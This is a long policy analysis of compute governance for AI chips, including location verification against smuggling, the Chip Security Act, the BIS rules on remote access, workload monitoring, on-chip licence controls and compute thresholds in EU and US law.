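CSET also compared on-site inspection with ping-based verification to see which finds more smuggled chips per dollar. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of smuggled chips it would be expected to detect. On-site inspection did not beat ping-based verification in any of them.

The result makes sense because, once the servers are running, checking another thousand chips costs almost nothing, whereas inspectors have to travel to each new site. But the study's detection figures come from a model, and nobody has yet measured them in practice. Any such model needs figures for how many chips smugglers divert, how often location checks reveal a diverted chip, and how often an inspector notices one missing. The ranking holds across many combinations of assumptions in the 10 million scenarios, but it could still be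 wrong if all the scenarios share a mistaken assumption, such as leaving out a way of cheating.

The ranking is also per dollar, so it does not mean that ping checks would find everything an inspector could find by, for example, opening a crate in a warehouse.

Earlier cost estimates vary. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* later reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, the same yearly cost that CSIS gives. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers for three years. The 2024 estimate is more plausible if the operator can use servers that cloud companies already run, as a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips did with Google's cloud.

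### Chips that do not answer

A chip cannot answer a ping while it is packed in a crate. Avellar points out that location verification offers little visibility during shipping and storage, and smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. A chip diverted at that stage may never connect to a server, and a Chinese data centre has a strong incentive to keep it offline.

The warning sign is therefore usually a chip that doesn't respond. Officials can notice this only if they have a list of the chips that should respond, so IAPS wants to combine ping checks with a register of who owns each chip and where it is.

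A chip may also be silent for innocent reasons, such as its owner switching it off, sending it for repair, storing it or setting up the firewall badly. The more common these cases are, the less likely it is that a silent chip has been smuggled. Suppose a million exported chips are on the list and smugglers have diverted 30,000 of them, all of which stay silent. If 2% of the honestly held chips are also silent in a given month, that adds 19,400 silent chips, and about three in five of all silent chips will be smuggled. If 10% of the honestly held chips are silent, fewer than one in four silent chips will be smuggled.

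These numbers are invented, and no published figure shows which case is closer to the truth. Patterns among the silent chips would help investigators. Twenty silent chips scattered across a large data centre are probably broken, whereas a company whose 2,000 new chips have never reported would warrant an inspection. *Location Verification for AI Chips* also proposes that owners report when they sell or retire a chip, which would explain some of the missing reports.

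Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract its secret key. That would undermine the whole check, because the server recognises the chip only by its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and a smuggler could have thousands of chips to study.

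Researchers who favour ping checks do not claim they are foolproof. IAPS expects them to deter most smugglers, though perhaps not a state. Feldgoise says the checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would prevent. The leads could still be valuable to an agency with few investigators. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

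Even if every chip reported its location accurately, that would not show who was using it, and this gap has already affected policy. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Chinese companies had used these countries to get computing power for training. If that was the main concern, proof that the chips had stayed in Malaysia would not have resolved it.

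Location verification also does not disable the chips it finds. If a ping check located 5,000 chips in a Chinese data centre, the United States could prosecute the sellers and refuse to supply them again, but the chips would keep running. A government would need another kind of control to halt a training run on them.

### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS, it covers the export categories for high-performance AI chips and requires exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

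The bill does not require ping checks; companies could also use on-site inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. A sworn statement is much weaker than anything CSET would accept, since it depends on the honesty of the company making it. The choice of methods therefore matters as much as the duty to verify. If the Commerce Department accepted sworn statements, smugglers could evade the requirement by lying, as they already do on customs forms.

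Under a clause quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, the bill also cannot be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause gives two examples, a kill switch and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. It only prevents the government from using this law to compel such functions, although the Action Fund describes them as forbidden. Chipmakers could still add them voluntarily, and Congress could require them in another law, as Representative Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would.

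Lawmakers have changed the timetable. The bill as introduced gave companies 180 days. An August 2025 version on the House Rules Committee (2025) site gave the Commerce Department one year to impose the requirement and limited it to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect. The requirement applied before a company exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country, so it would have reached some older chips when their owners resold them. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), from June 2026, opens with a requirement that the department assess possible mechanisms and consult the public. Industry groups had asked for a feasibility review before any mandate, so the change partly meets their request.

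The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lawmakers pressed harder that month after news reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling.

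Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks said the text had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

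If the final version keeps a one-year deadline and takes effect around the end of 2026, the requirement would begin around the start of 2028. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, chips sold during 2028 would make up about three-fifths of the world's AI compute by January 2029. The rule would cover only the exported share of those chips, plus any older chips brought under it by resale. A government acting in 2029 would have location records for many of the newest chips outside the United States, but for few other chips.

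### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia resisted compulsory tracking until late 2026. When lawmakers proposed tracking devices for AI chips, the company replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* contrasts that statement with Nvidia's new policy.

Nvidia already had much of the technology for location verification. In December 2025 it announced a free tool, later called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data centre operators monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story in Republic World, described how the software could also estimate which country a chip was in from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, the same principle as ping-based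 verification. Nvidia presented the tool as optional and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors.

Foster, a Democrat who used to be a particle physicist and has designed chips, had argued since May 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts told Reuters they agreed. In November 2026 Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical talks that "of course" they could meet the bill's requirements. He said they put nothing in writing and that he did not ask why the company had not introduced tracking voluntarily. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied his account, but the company's own software makes it believable.

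In early October, Nvidia was still playing down the problem. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which put the diversion alleged by prosecutors and journalists for 2024 and 2025 at about a sixth of the estimated compute owned by Chinese companies.

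On 30 November 2026, days before Huang testified to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia would also keep visiting customers' sites. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 275,000 that Malaysia alone imported in 2024 and 2025.

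The new policy leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, such as universities, ministries and ordinary businesses. It also relies on Nvidia's willingness to act against its own customers. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse. A front company that never intended to run a data centre would not install the software, so the policy would catch it only if Nvidia followed up on the missing reports.

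The third limit, a technical one, is that Nvidia supports attestation only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although Fleet Intelligence can also monitor the older Hopper generation. Without attestation, the servers cannot verify which chip is answering. The demonstration on H100s suggests that this limit reflects Nvidia's choice of which products to support more than a physical barrier, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was looking at options for older chips. For now, hundreds of thousands of Hoppers outside the United States remain without attestation.

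### What would settle the dispute

The two sides now disagree mainly about whether location checks work well enough to justify their cost and the distrust they might cause abroad, and less about whether the checks can work at all. Much of this could be known within a year if Nvidia published the results of its policy, or if BIS required it to.

The most useful figure would be the share of legitimately held chips that fail to respond in an ordinary month, broken down by country. If it were around 1% or 2%, investigators could follow up on most of the chips that didn't respond. At 10% or more, they would spend most of their time on faulty firewalls and spare parts, as critics of the bill predict. Nvidia could also publish how large an area its timing checks place a chip within in Malaysia, India or the United Arab Emirates. That would show whether the accuracy researchers achieved in Europe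 and the United States is also possible there.

Neither figure would reveal chips that passed when they should have failed. To find those, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of servers that had passed. If they examined 300 and found them all in place, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passing servers were elsewhere. Officials could also run trials in which they moved their own chips to another country and tried to disguise the move. A few successful disguises would be strong evidence against the method, because smugglers would have much more money at stake than the testers.

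Lost sales are harder to measure. The new requirement applies to foreign neoclouds but not to other foreign customers, so analysts could compare how the two groups' orders change in 2027. The November restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asia will distort that comparison because many of the affected buyers are neoclouds. The clearest evidence would therefore come from regions such as Europe, where neoclouds face the tracking requirement but shipments are not blocked.

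## Seeing and limiting what chips are used for

A government that can locate AI chips still needs a way to see what they are computing and a way to stop them. Officials can already learn a good deal about how rented chips are used from cloud companies' records. Researchers propose new hardware for cases where chip owners are determined to hide what they are doing, but nobody has yet built a working version.

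### What cloud companies already record

Cloud companies log each customer's chip types, hours and power use. Ansari notes that they also record how the chips were linked and how much data passed between them. A large training run should therefore stand out in these records without anyone opening the customer's files. The company can then end the run by suspending the account, as cloud companies already do when customers break their terms.

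Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, gave the US government a legal claim to some of this information. It required reports on large clusters and made cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who used their services to train a large model. A cluster counted as large if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, about as many as 100,000 H100s, and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Ansari takes the order as proof that officials could run such a system, but nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to deceive.

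Know-your-customer rules are also hard to draft. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to run detailed identity checks on their customers. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover almost any website where people type something in, including ordinary online storage.

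A rule based on the amount of compute would avoid most of that problem. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each cloud company counts a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The company would not look at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours at full speed, far more than someone storing photographs or hosting an online shop would use.

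A customer can evade this count by splitting the work, as money launderers split a large deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, an open-weight language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden the run as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. The jobs would not have to run at the same time. A developer could train for a week with one company, then copy the partly trained weights to another and continue there.

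To catch this, someone has to add up the counts from different companies and work out which customers are really the same. The second step requires identity checks that reach the people who ultimately own each customer, because a developer can set up 58 shell companies. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments agree on common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. This approach works without a treaty, but customers could still move to a country that had not joined.

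### Renting around export controls

Export controls on AI chips covered sales but for years left a gap for rentals. In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to a third country if they were "for an entity" based in China. BIS did not specify whether that included a Chinese company renting chips in, say, Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing power fell outside its rules because the cloud company shipped nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

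Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had become the third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips in the world. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents two-fifths of its AI compute. If that share refers to ChinaTalk's earlier total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies rent about 1.1 million, well above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

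BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence to receive advanced chips. A Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre that someone else owned.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a 132-page rule on renting, which took effect three days later. BIS stated in its *News and Updates* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

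Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS calculates these units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and so counts as 16,000 units, which makes the limit equal to 750 H100s. McGuire puts the limit at roughly 200 of the most advanced Blackwells. At full speed, 750 H100s would need about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

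BIS anticipated several ways around the limit:

- The licence requirement covers access through an intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company.
- It applies to chips already in place. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a licence, even if it had nothing to do with importing the chips.
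- Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The only notable exemption is for compute used purely to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do.

The rule also requires chip suppliers to obtain and keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' identities, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. A Malaysian cloud company, for example, will have to answer questions from the firm that sells it servers, even if it has never dealt with a US regulator.

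A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them. US-headquartered recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the parties, products, quantities and destination. BIS will soon have much of what a chip register would contain for those five countries. Malaysia's trade minister has also announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

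McGuire calls the rule real progress but says it has "one huge loophole" because it does not apply inside the United States. He expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia until BIS closes the loophole. The revoked executive order would at least have produced reports on large training runs by those customers. McGuire also expects smugglers to move to countries that chips can be exported to without a licence, such as Nepal or Bhutan.

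The limit may have another gap. BIS counts the compute that a company receives from one data centre, or from "linked" data centres that share their work, so a company that rented 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected data centres would apparently stay under the limit. Using those sites together for a single training run would link them, but the company could use them separately to run finished models for its customers. Even for the training run, each data centre would have to find out what the others were doing to know that they were linked.

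The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate the service of renting out chips. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly give the Commerce Department that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law. The Standard lists it among the proposals that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill. If the Act fails and a court rules against BIS, the limit on renting could disappear.

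BIS also says a licence was already required before November if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited firms that broke this requirement to report themselves. Lawyers writing in National Law Review openly doubt BIS's claim, because the practice had appeared lawful for years.

All of this depends on who the customer is. A government that wanted to ban a kind of model in 2029 could use the identity records to find large users of compute, but it would need other evidence of what they were building.

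### Telling training from other work

Workload classification software can supply some of that evidence by sorting the jobs in a cloud company's records. Ansari reports that a program trained on data from an MIT supercomputer recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. It relied on signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips and their memory were.

In everyday use, 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms, because most jobs are not training runs. Suppose a cloud company handles 10,000 jobs in a month, of which 200 are training runs, and the program misjudges one in twenty of each kind. It would find 190 of the training runs and wrongly flag 490 other jobs. Officials could avoid most false alarms by looking only at very large jobs.

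Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. The 95% accuracy figure comes from users who had no reason to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise a training run as something else. Accuracy also drops when a customer spreads the run over several providers. A classifier can distinguish AI training from climate modelling, but power use and network traffic don't show whether a developer is training a medical assistant or a model that can design a pathogen.

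Power monitoring is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the owner's software. Data centres already have electricity meters, and a large training run draws high, steady power for weeks. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. At a 10-megawatt site, that would be 1.5% of the total and hard to notice. Climate and molecular simulations can draw steady power too, and Ansari found no published figure for how often a power-based method would misclassify them as training.

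A meter is more useful for estimating the most a site could have computed. A 10-megawatt site can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the owner declared jobs totaling 2 × 10^25 FLOP, up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be unexplained, which is more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases one of its six proposed ways of checking compliance with a treaty on this kind of accounting. But chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the gap in the example could be ordinary inefficiency. Inspectors would need to know how fast a declared job could have run on that cluster and how much power it should have drawn. The paper lists this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

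Inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs were real. In one method, proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records the data used in between. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that part of the training on another computer and compares the result with the next saved copy. Both sides have to trust that computer, because the developer could rig its own and will not want its model to leak. A developer might also prepare code or data that fools the check, and current versions of the method have not been proven secure against that.

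Baker and colleagues include three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. These need little preparation and no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are to whoever ordered it.

### Controls inside the chip

A government needs hardware controls less inside its own borders, where it can send inspectors to a data centre and order the owner to stop a run. They matter most for chips in another country, or for an agreement between states that do not trust each other's reports.

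Location checks use attestation features that Nvidia built into current chips so that cloud customers could protect their data. In principle, a developer could also use these features to prove facts about a job, such as how much compute it took, without revealing the model. According to Ansari, the current versions do not support work that runs across several chips together, so they can't be used for any large training run.

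The cheapest way to meter a chip is to use its existing performance counters. Nvidia's H100 counts its own arithmetic operations, instructions, memory use, power and traffic with other chips. A licence could set a maximum for some of these, and extra circuitry would enforce it. The chipmaker would be the natural holder of the keys, since it already signs the chip's software. The main weakness is that Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and owners can reach them through the chip's software. Ansari therefore considers this the weakest approach against anyone determined to cheat. It could still suit domestic rules for cloud companies that intend to comply.

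*Licences that run out.* In a 2025 design by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari describes in detail, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each of which controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs:

1. The block generates a random number.
2. A licensing authority signs that number with its secret key.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in the chip during manufacture, and adds to its usage allowance.
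4. Computing uses up the allowance.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block disables its piece of circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

The random number changes each time, so an owner cannot reuse an old licence. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

This design measures how much a chip is used but not what it computes. An authority could refuse a licence to a developer it suspected of a forbidden training run, but the grounds for suspicion would have to come from another source, and the refusal would also stop the developer's lawful work. Whoever holds the signing key can switch off every chip that depends on it, so some proposals would require signatures from most or all of a group of governments.

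Having many blocks helps because the rest keep working if one is defeated. But the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective case, so an owner with the right equipment could attack them physically. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors is too few to hold the defences that bank cards and payment terminals need against such attacks.

RAND has described a gentler version in which a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its speed. Ten thousand H100s with expired licences would have the computing power of a hundred. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

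FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), proposed by Petrie and colleagues in 2025, would put a second, smaller processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. All instructions and data going to and from the AI chip would pass through the second processor, so it could monitor far more than a counter can. It could add up the operations of many chips without counting any twice, record digital fingerprints of the training data, and confirm that a developer ran a required safety test. If it accounted for all of a chip's computing, it could also prove that the chip had done nothing else, such as a forbidden run.

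The processor would hold its own secret keys and erase them if someone opened the case. It could also permanently disable the chip by destroying tiny fuses. A group of governments could control the licences. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the processor, so that every country can check it for back doors.

Putting the controls in a single control processor makes them easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats that processor defeats all of them. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this design would slow the AI chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early ones to be less secure and think strong physical protection could take several years. They also doubt that chips will ever enforce rules fully automatically, partly because governments would see that as a violation of their sovereignty. Baker and colleagues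 think engineers could fit some devices of this kind to chips already in use, which would avoid much of the wait for old chips to be replaced. The strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

How secure these designs have to be depends on the opponent. Ansari expects a company trying to avoid a licence fee to look for software flaws, which good engineering can mostly prevent. A well-funded criminal group could also attack the hardware. A state could take individual chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of them would be far too expensive. The state would do better to introduce a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore argues that cheating should cost companies and criminals more than complying. For states, the standard is that tampering should leave evidence inspectors can find, as nuclear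 inspectors expect of seals on equipment.

Representative Foster's plan to make every advanced chip confirm its licence before connecting would rely on the same kind of licence. Ansari thinks licence checks built on existing chip features are feasible in the near term, but that versions able to withstand a state that physically holds the chips still need research. An early law would therefore work better on owners who bought their chips legally than on its main target, buyers of smuggled chips in China. Ansari advises governments to fund the research first, because a mandate for hardware that does not exist would be unenforceable and would damage regulators' credibility.

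### How ready each method is

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already have a working system, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because their easy and strong versions differ in readiness.

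| Rating | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Cloud records; workload classification with cooperative users; rough power monitoring; trade data; on-site inspection | Suspending cloud accounts; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Know-your-customer rules; classification that resists evasion; location checks by software; chip registers; attestation with existing features | Limits on cluster size through outside networks; full controls on chip factories and their suppliers |
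| Requires R&D | Meters in chips; attestation of whole training jobs; proof of training; FlexHEG | Off-switches in chips; remote shutdown; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that several governments must approve with their keys | Limits on links between chips, built into the chips |

The mechanisms near the top suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. A treaty with an inspection body needs more than these, because a state may help its own developers cheat. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of such a treaty: meters in chips, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, on-site inspection and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four have no working prototype. Inspectors can already visit a data centre, but there are too few to watch it continuously.

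These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. At least one rating is also out of date. Ansari placed know-your-customer rules in the near term because cloud companies would have to coordinate, but seven months later BIS required chip suppliers to demand customer records from data centres worldwide.

### Trials that would settle feasibility

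The methods that use existing records would cost the least to test. A cloud company could let a team of experts disguise training runs however they liked among its ordinary jobs, while another team tried to find them using the company's records and power meters. The test would measure the size of the largest run that escaped detection and the number of ordinary jobs wrongly flagged. If experts could regularly hide a run of 10^25 FLOP, no government should rely on classification to enforce a ban.

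The same data centre could test compute accounting. Its operators would declare all their jobs except one, and inspectors would use power readings and re-runs of parts of the training to try to work out how much computing was undeclared. Baker and colleagues call for such pilot programmes and for small clusters that rival parties can jointly secure, and suggest AI companies could volunteer.

Someone still has to build the hardware for controls inside chips. Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured Petrie's security blocks or the FlexHEG processor, or tested either against physical attack. A first prototype could show how much the controls slow the AI chip. Researchers would then give copies to well-funded testers, who would try to break them, and measure how much it cost to defeat each design.

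The cost of unlocking each chip matters more than whether anyone can do it. If a smuggled chip were worth about $25,000, roughly the price of an H100, few smugglers would spend weeks of laboratory work unlocking each one, even if the attack always worked. But the design would fail if testers found a single software flaw that unlocked every copy, however hard that flaw was to find.

Chipmakers have little reason to pay for such tests unless they gain something. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga, would make exporting easier for them in return. Under the proposal, BIS would let a firm in certain countries import up to 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. Chipmakers would have to show that the features worked, for example by paying outside experts to attack them or rewarding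 people who found flaws. Features that limit a chip's misuse could qualify from ten months after the rule began. Burga would exclude China and Russia because a state could probably get around the features.

The November rule abolished the licence exemption that Burga planned to amend. BIS could still apply the idea to the licences it now requires for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, by approving applications faster for chips that have passed hostile testing. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

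## Whether rules based on amounts of compute will still work later

Chip meters and cloud records help a regulator only if lawmakers have decided how much compute should attract attention. The European Union and three US states have already set thresholds, and developers that train a model with more compute take on extra duties. The treaty proposals would ban training above similar thresholds. These thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

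### The numbers in current law

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject the argument that safeguards already make a model safe. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold, for instance because of its test results or number of users.

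The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute themselves before the main training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be above that threshold. One common method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours at half their top speed, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

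Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. A developer has to include any further training after the first big run, so it can't restart the count by calling the next version a new model. It also has to include compute used to generate private training data, even data it threw away. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and the helper models that score answers during training.

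The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those requests concerned security, monitoring and copyright, not compute. The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading reply. It can also test a model itself, although Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Testing shows what a model can do, not how much compute went into it. A company that falsified its compute records would be hard to catch unless officials had cloud or power data to compare them with.

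California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning toward the threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In all three states, the heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislators first defined these large developers by their compute, then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

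New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most duties under Illinois's law begin a year later, including the first state requirement for yearly outside audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. The Trump administration's order on voluntary reviews of advanced models sets no numerical threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify.

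### Pressure to raise the threshold

The Commission is legally required to update the EU's compute threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It has not done so yet. The Commission's *Article 51* page still listed 10^25 on 27 July 2026, the day a set of amendments to the Act took effect.

Nearly all the pressure on the EU AI Act's compute threshold is to raise it. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold outdated in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025). Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly, because the Act has no formula for adjusting it. Even 10^26 may soon cover many companies' models. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed it today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

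Raising the compute threshold makes sense if the aim is to pick out the leading models, which is how the European Commission describes it. It makes less sense if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen does not become safer when other companies train bigger ones.

### What 10^26 FLOP takes

Suppose the H100s in a large training run reach 35% of their top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them would then do about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day and need about 330 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand would need about 33 days. Few developers would wait eleven months for a model, so a run of this size is usually done by a company with tens of thousands of chips.

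If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand chips could train the model in 33 days, and a thousand could train it in 330. This equally capable model would fall outside all three state laws and be exactly at the EU's threshold. After a second tenfold cut, a thousand chips would need 33 days and a hundred would need 330.

The 35% figure matters much less than the methods do. At 50%, which the Commission uses in its examples, the 330 days fall to about 230.

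### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Developers that obey the law will report their runs. For those that don't, a threshold works only if someone can find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a threshold can get before enforcement fails. They start from the principle that every group of chips big enough to break an agreement has to be under control, and divide the work into three problems:

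- *Escape from control.* Inspectors have to make sure that declared sites do no forbidden work. They can use cameras, power measurements and re-runs of declared jobs, and as a last resort they can cut the site's power.
- *Uncontrolled new chips.* Officials have to track each chip from the factory to a monitored site, refuse transfers elsewhere and stop production at any factory they cannot track.
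- *Hidden capacity.* Someone has to find existing chips whose owners never declared them.

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared offer much more for monitoring declared sites than for overseeing chip production or finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect solutions to the first two problems to keep working as the compute threshold falls. Inspectors at declared sites monitor chips one by one, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but not impossible, and very few factories can make advanced chips. Smaller hidden sites are harder to find, and they expect efforts to find them to fail first.

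If governments tracked new chips perfectly, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began. The scale of smuggling into China suggests that they would have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether enforcement is technically possible. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer graphics cards, and what governments would do after finding a violation.

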